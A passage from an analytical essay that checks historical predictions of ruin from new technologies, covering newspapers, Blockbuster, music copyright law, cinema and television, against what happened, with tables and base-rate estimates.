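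Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, had the most to fear, and its chief executive, Jim Keyes, described the danger differently at different times. In January 2010 he told investors that the next 12 to 18 months would be very challenging, and that Netflix streaming and Redbox, which rented discs from kiosks, were "certainly taking some of the demand out of the market" (Kiosk Marketplace's *Blockbuster CEO says redbox, Netflix pose formidable challenges in 2010* (2010)). Yet Fierce Video's *Blockbuster CEO rips Netflix's 'older' offerings as his company sinks* describes him belittling Netflix's catalogue in a newspaper interview. Blockbuster had lost $558.2 million the previous year and was closing 1,000 stores.

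Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010, and one store survives, in Oregon. Keyes has since blamed the press for its collapse, saying that bad publicity "can create a run on the bank". His own warning to investors counts against that explanation, and so does a regret he described to Raconteur. He wished Blockbuster had secured the film catalogue of the online service Movielink, saying this would have left Netflix "very little to stream". Still, Redbox was taking customers too, so the verdict for Blockbuster is "loss occurred but cause disputed". Whether it was also a miss depends on how early a warning has to come, since Keyes warned investors in the year of the bankruptcy, too late to be much use.

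### A sceptic's forecast and the newspapers

Lemley, who worked outside the threatened industries, also dismissed the threat. In the abstract of his essay, Lemley (2010), dated 10 August 2010, he argued from past false alarms that "It is likely the sky isn't falling this time either." He was answering record companies, film studios and newspapers, which complained that they couldn't compete with free products. He pointed out that the newspapers were competing with their own articles, which they had put online for free.

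The table compares American newspapers with recorded music. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) gives newspaper revenue from advertising and readers' payments, and its *Employment in newspaper newsrooms* gives newsroom jobs. The count of all newspaper jobs is a federal series in FRED's *Employment for Information*. The last two columns are adjusted for consumer price inflation. The music figures up to 2010 are Liebowitz's, and the later ones use the trade association's totals.

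| Year | Newspaper advertising | All newspaper jobs | Newsroom jobs | Newspaper revenue, change since 1999 | Recorded-music revenue, change since 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $48.7 billion | 459,000 | – | +1% | −5% |
| 2005 | $49.4 billion | 395,600 | 72,600 | −10% | −31% |
| 2010 | $25.8 billion | 266,600 | 55,260 | −52% | −68% |
| 2015 | $20.4 billion | 201,100 | 44,120 | −61% | about −66% |
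| 2020 | $9.6 billion | 120,200 | 30,820 | −77% | – |
| 2022 | $9.8 billion | 106,000 | – | −79% | – |
| 2024 | – | 89,800 | – | – | about −35% |
| 2025 | – | 82,200 | – | – | – |

Newspapers did much worse than recorded music after 2010, even though recorded music had lost more up to then and a forecast based on those losses would have favored newspapers.

The fair baseline for Lemley's forecast is 2009, the last full year before it, and the 15 years ended in August 2025. Newspaper advertising fell 74% after inflation between 2009 and 2022, and total revenue fell 58%. Total revenue fell below half its 2009 level in 2020, during the pandemic, and had not recovered two years later. Jobs fell below half their 2009 level in 2019, before the pandemic, and were down 72% by 2025.

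Pew's revenue figures since 2013 are estimates based on publicly traded companies, of which only four were left by 2022, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Newsroom jobs are a less clear case, having fallen 49% between 2009 and 2020, just short of the threshold for ruin. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special edition of BLS data for Newspaper Week* (2024) lists 15,250 reporters and 14,670 editors at newspapers in May 2023. That total would put the decline just past the threshold, but the earlier counts also included photographers. Some of the people who left newspapers are presumably still journalists. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* explains that the federal count of newspaper jobs includes newspapers' own websites but not other online publishers.

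The internet is the main suspected cause of newspapers' falling revenue. *Stop the Presses?*, a Congressional Research Service report by Cho, describes how websites and apps competed with newspapers for readers and advertisers. Newspapers' online advertising grew from nothing to $3.1 billion between 2000 and 2020, but this did not replace what they lost in print. The 2008 recession did a lot of damage, but revenue kept falling even when the economy grew again. For newspapers as businesses, the prediction of ruin is "borne out" and Lemley's dismissal of it is "not borne out".

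The newspapers were only partly right to blame free articles for their losses. Most of the lost money had come from advertisers, while what readers paid fell by only about 15% after inflation between 2009 and 2022. Lemley suggested that people would pay for a source they could trust even when the underlying content was free, and some did.

Those readers went mostly to a few big papers. Pew's estimate of weekday circulation fell from 34.7 million in 2016 to 20.9 million in 2022. With the digital subscribers of the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal included, the total rose to 43.0 million, although subscriptions and circulation are not quite the same thing. The number of American newspapers dropped from 7,325 in 2005 to 4,490 in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports that about three papers close each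 week and that traffic to local papers' websites has fallen by half.

For recorded music, Lemley's dismissal of the threat is "borne out", since American revenue, adjusted for inflation, almost doubled between the mid-2010s and 2024. But one of his reasons was poor. He wrote that Americans made more legal music purchases in 2008 than ever before, 70% of them downloads. That total makes sense only if a single track counts as one purchase, the same as an album, and revenue that year was 59% below its 1999 level.

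One success and one failure don't make him a bad forecaster, because he wrote "likely". If each industry had an 80% chance of escaping ruin, and their fates were independent, there was a 36% chance that at least one of the two would be ruined. A single forecast for several industries also leaves out which one is in danger, which a newspaper publisher in 2010 would have wanted to know.

The published essay, from 2011, is more cautious. Lemley allowed that the predictions of ruin might be right this time, and was "quite confident" only that the content industry would have a future. That prediction is very safe, because it would hold even if nine in ten newspapers had closed.

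### The same people, sometimes

Some people both dismissed a technology and warned about it. The leaders of the musicians' union hoped that sound film was a fad, but within a few years the union was paying for cartoons of robots to warn the public about it. Richard Parsons of AOL Time Warner gave the Senate both an optimistic forecast and a dire one at the same hearing in 2001. Bewkes and Keyes each dismissed Netflix and also complained about the business it was taking.

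The audience may explain some of this, since anyone asking Congress for a royalty gains by sounding desperate, while a chief executive gains by reassuring shareholders. But Keyes was gloomier with his investors than with a newspaper.

Neither a new product's crudeness nor its origin outside the industry is enough to explain why people dismissed a threat. MP3 files were crude in 1995, when people made them on home computers with a program from a floppy disk, but Sousa was alarmed by gramophones that were too quiet for a dance. Napster was as much an outsider to the record companies as Netflix was to the film studios, yet the record companies took it to court.

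A handful of quotations isn't enough to choose between these explanations, especially since people remember most of the quotations because they were wrong. To test the explanations properly, a researcher would have to collect every comment on a new technology from, say, several years of Billboard, and sort the comments into alarms and dismissals before looking up how the technology had done. The researcher would also have to record which technologies the magazine never mentioned.

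## Warnings that changed the law

People who warned of ruin often wanted a new law, and sometimes they got one. In 1907 the Authors and Composers' Copyright League told a New York newspaper that without copyright reform composers would "have no incentive to write or compose" (Wu 2004, *Copyright's Communications Policy*). Congress reformed the law two years later and composers went on writing, but this doesn't show that the League was wrong, because its prediction was only about the old law.

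The League's warning was a conditional forecast, so it applied only while its condition held. Such a forecast is also self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the ruin it predicts.

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst without repairs, the town repairs it, and the dam holds. This shouldn't count against the engineer, but it isn't evidence of good judgment either, since an engineer who gave the same warning about every dam would have an equally good record. The best available test is to look at similar dams that towns chose not to repair.

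The claim that the law saved the music trades has three premises:

1. Without new protection, the group named in the warning would have been ruined.
2. The warning led lawmakers or judges to grant protection.
3. The protection stopped the loss or replaced the lost income.

Wu, a law professor, gives a reason to expect dire warnings even when nobody is in danger. An incumbent facing a more efficient rival can try to shut the rival out or make it pay, and both usually require government help. Nobody can predict what the government will do, so both sides spend heavily on persuasion.

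### Piano rolls and the 2-cent royalty

While Congress considered the bill that Sousa supported, publishers were trying to win control over piano rolls in court. They lost in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), a U.S. Supreme Court case about piano rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The Aeolian Company had agreed to take the case to the Supreme Court in return for exclusive contracts with publishers, according to a study by the law professor Harry Henn in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960).

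Congress had also heard the warning about an Aeolian monopoly, and a House committee found that the company had contracts with more than 80 leading publishers. Senator Smoot told the interested groups to agree on a bill, and they settled on the compulsory licence. Only the record makers objected to the 2-cent rate, which they thought too high for cheap records. Legislators considered 2 cents to be about 5% of the manufacturer's price. Some rival bills would have given composers 10% of the retail price.

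The royalty brought in little at first. Americans bought about 27.5 million records in 1909, so 2 cents on each would have come to $550,000 a year, but the law covered only songs published after 1 July 1909. Composers believed the most popular songs sold 100,000 to 150,000 records, which would have earned $2,000 to $3,000 for the writer and publisher to share. Sheet music sales were still worth far more. So the royalty can hardly have saved composers from ruin in Sousa's 15 years, and they probably weren't facing ruin anyway.

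The Engelberg Center, a law institute at New York University, points out that nearly all the great American standards date from the decades after *White-Smith*. But Congress overrode that ruling the next year, so they aren't evidence of what songwriters would have done without a royalty.

The 1909 Act became much more important once people stopped buying sheet music. By about 1950 records were the industry's main product, and without the Act songwriters would have had no legal claim to a share of the income from them. They might still have sold record companies the first chance to record a new song, but any competitor could then have recorded it without paying. This is the best evidence that a law averted ruin, although the danger came decades later than Sousa expected.

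The warning about Aeolian may also have prevented the monopoly it predicted. The treasurer of White-Smith, the publisher that lost the case, said that opponents had "greatly exaggerated and distorted" the danger of a monopoly. Nobody could test that claim once every manufacturer could use any song that had been recorded.

### ASCAP and the broadcasters

ASCAP could charge radio stations under existing law. Composers had held a right over public performances since 1897, and in 1917 the Supreme Court held that a restaurant had to pay for music even if it charged nothing at the door. In 1925 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to a Cincinnati station that had broadcast the song "Dreamy Melody". Most stations were paying ASCAP by about 1931, two years before "The Murder of Music" came out, so the brochure can't have won songwriters this protection.

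It was the broadcasters who wanted the law changed. In 1924 they unsuccessfully asked Congress to exempt radio. They later got bills against ASCAP introduced in 35 states and passed in ten, but Wu reports that courts soon struck these laws down.

In 1940 ASCAP, which had been collecting 5% of stations' receipts, asked the networks for 7.5%, according to Time's *Radio* column of May 1941. The networks and most stations dropped all ASCAP music on 1 January 1941. They played old songs such as "I Dream of Jeanie", Latin American music, and the country and rhythm-and-blues songs that ASCAP had thought beneath it. They also played songs from BMI, a rival society they had set up. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* describes how ASCAP gave in that autumn and accepted 2.75% from network programmes and 2.25% from local ones. It had also signed a consent decree, a settlement with the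 Justice Department that limited how it could sell licences.

Radio paid ASCAP an estimated $5.2 million in 1940 and would have paid about $9 million under ASCAP's proposals, according to a BMI official in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1942). The official expected ASCAP to get $2.5 million and BMI $1.5 million in 1942. BMI had an interest in making the savings look large, and Time's figures imply that ASCAP took about $4.75 million in 1940. On either 1940 figure, ASCAP's radio income was expected to fall by about half in two years because of a dispute over price, not a new technology.

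Songwriters as a whole lost less, because BMI paid people whom ASCAP had left out. Time (1941) reported that BMI sent $150,000 to more than 1,000 publishers and composers for radio performances in the first quarter of 1941. At ASCAP, about 280 members received 97% of the writers' share in 1938, while another 825 divided the other 3%, according to *Portrait of a "Protector"*, a hostile pamphlet from the National Association of Broadcasters.

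The right to charge for performances eventually became very valuable. ASCAP's revenue from all sources was $1.274 billion in 2019 (Nicholson, 2020, *ASCAP Reports Record-Breaking 2019 Revenues And Distributions*), about 36 times its 1932 revenue after adjusting for inflation. Performance fees replaced much of what songwriters lost when sheet music declined, but Congress had granted the right to charge them before radio existed.

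### Levies on blank tape

In 1982 the record companies asked Congress for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes, and the Justice Department partly supported them. In testimony held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Copyright (Audio and Video Issues) (4)*, Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Rose told a House subcommittee that home taping appeared to have significantly harmed the record industry, though he thought the harm to film studios was less clear. He recommended a charge on blank audio tapes but not on recorders, because the number of tapes people bought was the best measure of how much they copied.

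Rose disliked regulation but saw no alternative. If copyright owners could sue the tape makers, who have no control over what people record, a single owner who refused permission might stop all sales of tape. A levy would avoid this, but people who recorded only their own music would have to pay it too, and Congress did not pass one.

West Germany introduced a charge on recorders in 1965 and added one on blank tapes in 1985. By 1991, 17 countries had laws to compensate copyright owners for private copying, according to testimony by Ralph Oman, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992). Many of those countries paid foreigners only if their home country had a similar law, so American musicians missed out on the payments.

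A modest levy could not have made up for the losses the industry claimed. Warner estimated that Americans spent about $600 million a year on blank cassettes for music. A levy of 3%, the rate Congress later chose for digital tapes, would have raised $18 million. That is about 3% of the $630 million loss implied by the Office of Technology Assessment's upper bound, and 12% of the $150 million implied by the electronics lobby's estimate. To replace the whole $630 million, a levy would have had to roughly double the price of a tape.

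The natural test is to compare record sales in countries with and without a levy, before and after it began. Britain and America didn't tax ordinary cassettes, and album sales per person grew in both between 1973 and 2000, so an industry could grow without a levy. The figures for the world outside America can't complete the comparison because they combine countries that had levies with countries that didn't. Sales are also an incomplete measure because they don't include the levy payments that musicians and companies receive.

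### The Audio Home Recording Act

Digital audio tape revived the dispute in the late 1980s, because people could copy it repeatedly without losing quality. Senator Dennis DeConcini had introduced a bill on home taping in 1981, but it never passed. He introduced another in 1991, after record companies and electronics makers had agreed on the terms. The bill set a royalty of 2% on digital recorders, up to $8 for a machine with one deck and $12 for one with two, and 3% on blank digital tapes and discs. Recorders had to include a circuit that let people copy an original as often as they liked but stopped them copying the copies. In return, people could tape music at home without being sued. Congress passed the bill in 1992 as the Audio Home Recording Act.

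The companies had asked for a royalty on all taping but got one only on digital recorders, which hardly anybody owned. Even if Americans had bought a million single-deck recorders a year, the royalty would have brought in at most $8 million. Ordinary cassettes remained exempt. Oman defended the exemption by arguing that teenagers who taped on cassettes had little money to spend on records anyway, while people who could afford $800 for a digital recorder would otherwise have bought a second copy for the car.

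Oman also predicted that "digital technology will take off" once the bill passed, but digital audio tape did not. Picker's *Copyright and Innovation* (2013) suggests that copyright perhaps killed it, and Senator Orrin Hatch told the 1991 hearing that the dispute had kept most American music fans from buying it. But recorded tapes cost $25 each, and the MiniDisc also flopped in America, even though it arrived after Congress had settled the legal question. If the dispute did kill digital tape, the record companies may have removed a real threat, but it is equally possible that they removed a harmless product.

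The Act gave record companies little protection against the technology that followed digital tape. It covered machines made for recording music, not general-purpose computers, which is why the companies failed to stop the Rio music player in 1999.

### The Napster ruling

In 2001 the record companies largely succeeded in getting the courts to make Napster block their songs. A federal appeals court held that Napster, unlike the maker of a video recorder, still controlled its system after people began using it and could search its central list for infringing songs. Napster shut down its network that July.

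The court gave Lars Ulrich the ruling he wanted, a nearly complete victory, but American record companies still went on to lose well over half their revenue. The Congressional Research Service describes 11 consecutive years of decline before consumers' spending levelled off in 2015. Newer programs let people share files without a central list, so shutting down one company no longer stopped them, and anyone willing to break the law could still get music for free.

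Napster charged its users nothing, so any new income had to come from licensed services. Downloads brought in $4.1 billion worldwide in 2013, which did not make up for the fall in CD sales. Subscriptions later did much better, and the ruling against Napster may have helped. If Napster had won, a company like Spotify could have offered the same songs without paying for them, or at least threatened to. But people also switched to subscriptions because they were cheap and convenient, and no one can know how much record companies would have earned if the court had ruled the other way.

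### When the law gave no protection

In 1981 an appeals court held that taping television programmes at home infringed copyright and that the makers of video recorders could be liable. Film studios hoped to use the ruling to obtain a royalty. In the Betamax case of 1984, named after Sony's recorder, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by five votes to four. It held that people could tape a programme to watch later, and that Sony could sell its recorders because they had substantial lawful uses. The majority cited *White-Smith* as a precedent for leaving new technology to Congress. Congress gave the studios no royalty, but home video still flourished.

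One more vote for the studios would probably have led to a royalty. The video business would very likely have boomed anyway, and the studios could then have wrongly credited the law with saving them. It is easy to make the same mistake wherever lawmakers did grant protection and the industry survived.

American record companies also received no royalty on home taping throughout the 1980s, yet their revenue recovered from the slump, so they did not need a levy to survive.

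The effect of broadcast radio is harder to interpret. Record sales collapsed after 1921, as one would expect if companies needed protection from radio, but the Depression probably caused much of the collapse. Sales later recovered even though stations still paid nothing for the recordings they played. Artists are now seeking $300 million a year from radio, which is less than 2% of American recorded-music revenue but could matter a great deal to some performers.

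| Case | Protection | Does it support the claim that law averted ruin? |
|---|---|---|
| Songwriters and records | 2-cent royalty from 1909 | Not before the 1920s, but probably yes once sheet music collapsed |
| Songwriters and radio | Performance fees | Only in part, because the right was older than the warnings |
| Tape levies abroad | Charges on tapes or recorders | Cannot be decided |
| American home taping before 1992 | None | No |
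| Digital audio tape | Small royalty and a limit on copying | Cannot be decided |
| Napster | Closure in 2001 | No, because ruin followed; its part in the later recovery cannot be decided |
| Video recorders | None | No |
| Recordings on American radio | None | Cannot be decided |

Lawmakers may have granted protection mainly where the danger was real. If so, the trades they refused were fairly safe all along, and their survival shows nothing about the trades they protected. This is somewhat plausible for video recorders, since the Justice Department doubted the harm to film studios even in 1982. It is much less plausible for home taping. The department told Congress that the harm to record companies was "demonstrated" and perhaps very substantial, but Congress still refused a levy, and within a few years the companies were earning more than before.

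## How often ruin followed the predictions

Lawmakers and judges acted on only a few of the old warnings, so most can be fairly checked against what happened. The table below gives verdicts on claims by people in the music trades that a new technology was ruining some group or soon would.

| Year | Speaker | Claim | Expected victim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Sousa | Amateurs will disappear | People who play at home | Not borne out |
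| 1906 | Sousa | Teachers will lose their calling | Music teachers | Not borne out |
| 1906 | Sousa | People no longer buy cheap instruments as they did | Instrument makers | Not borne out |
| 1906 | Sousa | The country band is doomed | Town bands | Too vague |
| 1906 | Sousa | Taste will deteriorate | American music | Too vague |
| 1906 | Sousa | Unpaid composers will stop writing | Composers | Too vague |
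| 1929 | Weber | Sound film is ending theatre work | Theatre musicians | Borne out |
| c. 1933 | ASCAP | Radio is destroying record sales | Record companies | Loss, cause disputed |
| c. 1933 | ASCAP | Radio is destroying sheet music | Publishers | Loss, cause disputed |
| c. 1933 | ASCAP | Composers are losing their income | Songwriters | Too vague |
| 1981 | British record companies | Home taping is killing music | "Music" | Too vague |
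| 1982 | Cornyn | Little music will be left to tape | Record companies | Not borne out |
| 1982 | Yetnikoff | Taping costs up to $1 billion a year | Record companies | Not borne out |
| 1982 | Yetnikoff | Creative activity will dry up | Artists | Too vague |
| 1980s | Critics of sampling | Samples will displace players | Session musicians | Too vague |
| 2000 | Ulrich | The industry will not be viable | Record companies | Borne out |
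| 2000 | Ulrich | Diverse voices will disappear | New music | Not borne out |
| c. 2000 | Critics of file sharing | Performers will be ruined | Performers | Too vague |
| 2013 | Yorke | Recorded music is dying | The recording industry | Not borne out |
| 2013 | Yorke and Godrich | New artists will be unable to start | New artists | Not borne out |
| 2013 | Byrne | No creative content will be left | Everyone who makes it | Not borne out |
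| 2013 | Critics of Spotify | The typical musician will earn less | Working musicians | Too vague |
| 2026 | Drücke | Free sampling could undermine partnerships | Record companies and artists | Too vague |

Of these 23 claims, two are borne out, two describe a real loss with a disputed cause, nine are not borne out and ten are too vague to score. The table omits two groups that lost heavily, record shops and sellers of downloads, because nobody had clearly predicted their ruin. It also omits the forecast that mandatory clearance would end sample-based music, because that forecast was about a law, not a technology.

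### The base rate

Of the 13 claims in the table that are specific enough to score, two were right that the technology would ruin the group in question. With those 13 claims as the reference class, the raw base rate of ruin (the share of cases in which it happened) is 2/13, or 15%.

A raw share can mislead when there are few cases. Someone who had seen only one prediction of ruin, which failed, would get a base rate of 0% and conclude that such predictions never come true. A common correction, for k correct claims out of n, is

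estimated rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The formula follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. For the 13 claims, it gives 3/15, or 20%.

Under the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 6% and 39%, which are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 12.

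That range is very wide, from people in the music trades being right about ruin once in 16 times to about two times in five. If one prediction in three came true in the long run, a sample of 13 would still contain two or fewer correct ones about 14% of the time. The interval also accounts only for chance. It is valid only if all 13 verdicts are right and the claims are independent and typical, and at least the last two conditions are false.

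### Counting in other ways

The next table repeats the calculation under different rules.

| Rule | Borne out | Raw share | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 of 13 | 15% | 20% | 6–39% |
| Disputed causes count as borne out | 4 of 13 | 31% | 33% | 15–54% |
| Disputed causes left out | 2 of 11 | 18% | 23% | 7–44% |
| Ruin means losing a quarter | 2 of 14 | 14% | 19% | 6–36% |
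| Ruin means losing three quarters | 1 of 13 | 8% | 13% | 3–30% |
| Only claims about groups of people | 1 of 4 | 25% | 33% | 8–66% |
| Only claims about businesses or output | 1 of 9 | 11% | 18% | 4–39% |
| Heeded warnings left out | 1 of 8 | 13% | 20% | 4–43% |
| Record shops and downloads added | 3 of 15 | 20% | 24% | 9–42% |
| One verdict per episode | 2 of 5 | 40% | 43% | 15–73% |

Ruin followed 4 of the 13 predictions. That count includes two whose causes are disputed, about the record companies and sheet-music publishers of the 1930s, which did lose most of their sales. If only ruin caused by the technology counts, the figure is 2 of 13. There is also a case for leaving out both disputed claims, because ASCAP was mostly describing losses that had already happened.

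Lowering the threshold to a quarter makes little difference, because most of the failed predictions were wrong by a wide margin. Recorded-music revenue grew after 2013, for example, and the number of new recordings roughly tripled after Napster. One more claim, Warner's 1982 warning about jobs, meets the lower threshold because the American record industry lost about a third of its jobs, though the cause is disputed.

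If ruin means a loss of at least three quarters, Ulrich's prediction fails, because American revenue was down 70% by 2013. The theatre musicians are a borderline case, since they lost just under 75% or about 85% of their jobs, depending on the source. The table lists them as ruined.

Choosing whether to judge a prediction against an industry or an occupation is harder, because the same event can look ruinous by one measure and negligible by the other. The Census Bureau counted 166,000 musicians and music teachers in 1950, about the same as in 1930, so the loss of the theatre jobs hardly showed in the total. Weber's warning would look like a false alarm if it were judged against the whole occupation.

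Broad categories also partly explain a result by the economist James Bessen. Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* reports that, of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* adds that 32 others disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete, for a total of 38, or 14%. But an occupation had to disappear completely to count, and theatre musicians were never a census occupation of their own. Bessen's figure also covers all occupations, not just those that someone had predicted would disappear.

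Some predictions might count as wrong only because the warnings were heeded and protection prevented the ruin. Sousa and Ulrich both got protection, but excluding their five claims that could be scored, one correct and four wrong, leaves the estimate at 20%.

The estimate changes most, more than doubling, when each episode gets a single verdict. An episode counts as borne out in that row if any of its claims was right, which is a generous rule. Sound film and radio together count as one episode borne out and MP3 sharing as another, while the player piano, home taping and streaming were false alarms. Sampling is excluded because nobody made a scoreable prediction of ruin about it. The estimate rises because Sousa and the critics of Spotify each made several wrong claims, which now count only once per episode.

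### Quotations chosen to make a point

The claims people still quote are not a fair sample of those made. Copyhype (2011), a blog sympathetic to copyright owners, reprinted passages from 29 articles, speeches and legal briefs published between 2004 and 2011. All of them paired Sousa on mechanical music with Jack Valenti on the video recorder. Several came from organisations with an interest in looser copyright rules, including the American electronics makers' association, a venture capital association and a group of Canadian telecoms companies. One speaker said Sousa had predicted that the player piano would be the end of music in America, but Sousa wrote only of a "marked deterioration".

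None of those 29 passages mentions the theatre musicians. Someone who read them all would meet the same two false alarms repeatedly and might easily mistake them for a long record of failed predictions. Copyhype objected that people who compile such lists invent a single group, "the content industry", and then treat anybody's worry about any technology as evidence of that group's views. This criticism is fair, though a trade association that speaks for the whole group has little reason to object when critics also treat it as one.

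Lemley's essay has a longer list, but it also leaves out sound film, and some of his examples of false alarms are doubtful. He says that people in the 1920s were "perfectly happy to buy music" they could hear free on the radio, but American record sales fell by almost half in the early and mid 1920s. He answers the fear that photography would cost portrait painters their work by saying that the camera arguably changed art for the better, which doesn't address what happened to the painters. He also includes a television executive who called skipping advertisements on a digital recorder "theft", which was an accusation and not a forecast.

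Other collectors are open about their purpose. The Pessimists Archive (2020), which gathers old newspaper stories about new inventions, calls looking back at them "the best antidote to fear of the new". Techdirt's *The Many Killers Of The Music Industry* is a satire with invented quotations, including one in which Mozart worries about people playing his music at home. A reader commenting below it described "a century long unbroken string of false alarms", but also accepted that most of the changes had been a disaster for some part of the industry.

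The best test of such lists comes from public health. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, found 88 cases in which governments were said to have regulated a harmless product or activity. Most came from a handful of books and articles. When they checked each case against scientific reviews, only four were genuine false alarms: swine flu in America in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

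The figure of four depends on a strict definition. Hansen and Tickner required both that a government had acted and that scientists were highly confident there was no danger. According to a critical article on Cambridge Network, few cases could ever meet both conditions. A looser definition would include many more, such as the claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, which led to no regulation. But a third of the supposed false alarms were real dangers, whatever definition of regulation is used, so lists of the music industry's mistaken predictions also need checking.

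People mostly repeat the predictions that failed, as they do with dismissals, so the 15% base rate is probably too low. Weber's correct warning, for example, is treated as part of the history of sound film rather than as a prediction.

### Shared causes and missing witnesses

The 13 claims overlap, so they provide less information than 13 separate cases would. Sousa's predictions about amateurs, teachers and instruments all depended on whether children kept learning to play. Cornyn and Yetnikoff were talking about record sales in the same slump, and the three claims about streaming that can be scored all date from one year.

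The episodes are also connected. The compact disc rescued record companies in the 1980s, which made the warnings about home taping look foolish. It also helped raise revenue to the 1999 peak from which the losses to MP3 sharing began. If the disc had failed, home taping might have seemed more ruinous and MP3 sharing less so. And because all the episodes come from one industry, they share its copyright laws, trade associations and habit of asking Congress for help.

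A trade that disappears also leaves fewer people to say that its warnings were right. Record companies survived their losses and still publish statistics, employ lobbyists and appear in histories of the business. Nobody now speaks for the player-piano makers or the organists who lost their cinema jobs. The evidence on theatre musicians is good only because their union and a government office kept count. Similar groups may have given accurate warnings that nobody preserved. This, too, would make the true rate higher than the measured one, but there is no way to tell by how much.

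### Cinema, cable and the photocopier

Predictions in other industries are a partial check on the music figures. In about 1958, Time reported that cinema owners had "long warned" that films on television were destroying Hollywood, and that weekly cinema attendance had dropped by 7 million from the 1956 level after stations began showing large numbers of films.

Others in the trade disagreed. In about 1952 the industry's spokesman, Eric Johnston, told a convention that the real problem was taxes, according to Time. The federal tax on tickets came to five times the net profits of all American cinemas. Four years later a columnist in the cinema owners' own magazine wondered whether so many cinemas were closing because neighbouring ones all showed the same film for weeks (Boxoffice Pro's *A Century in Exhibition*).

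Cinema attendance fell steeply. *The Decline in Average Weekly Cinema Attendance* (Pautz, 2002) reports that Americans bought more than 90 million tickets a week in 1946, while Johnston put the number at close to 55 million. The film historian Douglas Gomery writes in *Who Killed Hollywood* that attendance halved and then halved again within 17 years of the peak, which implies about 23 million a week by 1963 if Pautz's figure is right. Hollywood released nearly 500 features a year in its heyday but struggled to release 200 by around 1970.

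Gomery nevertheless thinks television didn't cause the decline in cinema attendance. Attendance began to fall in 1946, when hardly anyone had seen a television, and many towns had no station until 1954. He blames the move to the suburbs and the baby boom. Young couples were buying houses miles from the city-centre cinemas, and they had small children and a mortgage. This explains the early losses well, but attendance fell by more than half after Johnston spoke, as television was reaching most homes.

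Frederic Stuart compared box-office receipts state by state and attributed 80% of the decline between 1948 and 1956 to television, according to Fickle Ears (2023). Comparing states is better than comparing national totals because television reached some states years before others. In Britain, admissions fell by 85% between 1955 and 1970, while the share of households with a television rose from a third to over nine in ten (UK Parliament's *Video killed the cinema's star*). Some scholars also blame the American antitrust action that stopped studios owning big cinema chains, but that can't explain the fall in Britain. The cinema owners' prediction is therefore "borne out", though less securely than the one about theatre musicians, and anyone persuaded by Gomery would call the cause disputed.

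The evidence on cable television and the photocopier is thin and comes mainly from Lemley. He describes an argument from the 1960s that nobody would bother to make new programmes if cable companies could relay broadcasts without permission, but he names no one who made it. In 1968 the Supreme Court let cable companies continue relaying broadcasts without permission, and in 1976 Congress brought them under copyright law with a compulsory licence. People kept making programmes during those eight years, and broadcasters later went to court to make cable companies carry their stations. The claim about programmes is "not borne out", though Lemley gives no figures for the broadcasters' income.

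The photocopier's best-known critic was Melville Nimmer, a leading copyright scholar, who wrote in 1972 that "the day may not be far off when no one need purchase books". Nimmer was not a publisher, and he didn't say that people would stop buying books, only that they might not need to buy them. But one publisher, Williams & Wilkins, was worried enough to sue the government over the copying of journal articles. It lost when the Supreme Court split evenly in 1975. Lemley says that books and journals seemed to thrive, again without giving figures. The fear that copying would end the sale of books is also "not borne out".

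Adding the three cases already scored outside music brings the non-music total to six. Cinemas and newspapers were ruined, the video recorder did not ruin film studios, the warnings about cable and photocopiers were false alarms, and the cause of Blockbuster's collapse is disputed. Counting only cinemas and newspapers gives two of six, or 33%, with a corrected estimate of 38% and a 90% interval of 13% to 66%. Pooling these cases with the 13 music claims gives 4 of 19, with a corrected estimate of 24% and a 90% interval of 10% to 40%. The extra cases are not a random sample, since two come from an author who was arguing that such warnings usually fail.

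### Studies of old forecasts

No systematic study seems to have measured how often trades' predictions of their own ruin came true. The closest work, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes why public worry about novels, radio and smartphones keeps returning and why research on it is often ineffective. Its abstract does not include the share of worries that proved correct, and the paper covers technology's effects on users rather than on competing trades. An LSE blog article about historical fears of machines concludes that economists who expected widespread idleness were largely wrong, but that displaced workers suffered real harm. By many estimates, labourers waited more than a working lifetime for their wages to catch up with productivity.

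Researchers have done more to check forecasts of when a technology or a social change would arrive. The largest study with a long horizon is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy chose documents from the 1960s to 2000 that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team extracted 761 forecasts clear enough to check and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the error in timing was at most 30% of the predicted time span, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 allowed anything from 1997 to 2003.

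By that standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) were correct, including 47 of 128 about technology but only 17 of 91 about the economy. Forecasts that relied on expert opinion did badly, with 10 of 61 correct. Among the methods with a reasonable number of cases, extending a measured trend did best, with 38 of 80 correct. Forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those looking ten years ahead.

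Other studies give different rates. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites work by Fye and colleagues, who used the same 30% rule and found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports Richard Albright's review of 100 forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. More than half had not come true, but about 80% of those about computers and communication had, compared with half or fewer in every other field.

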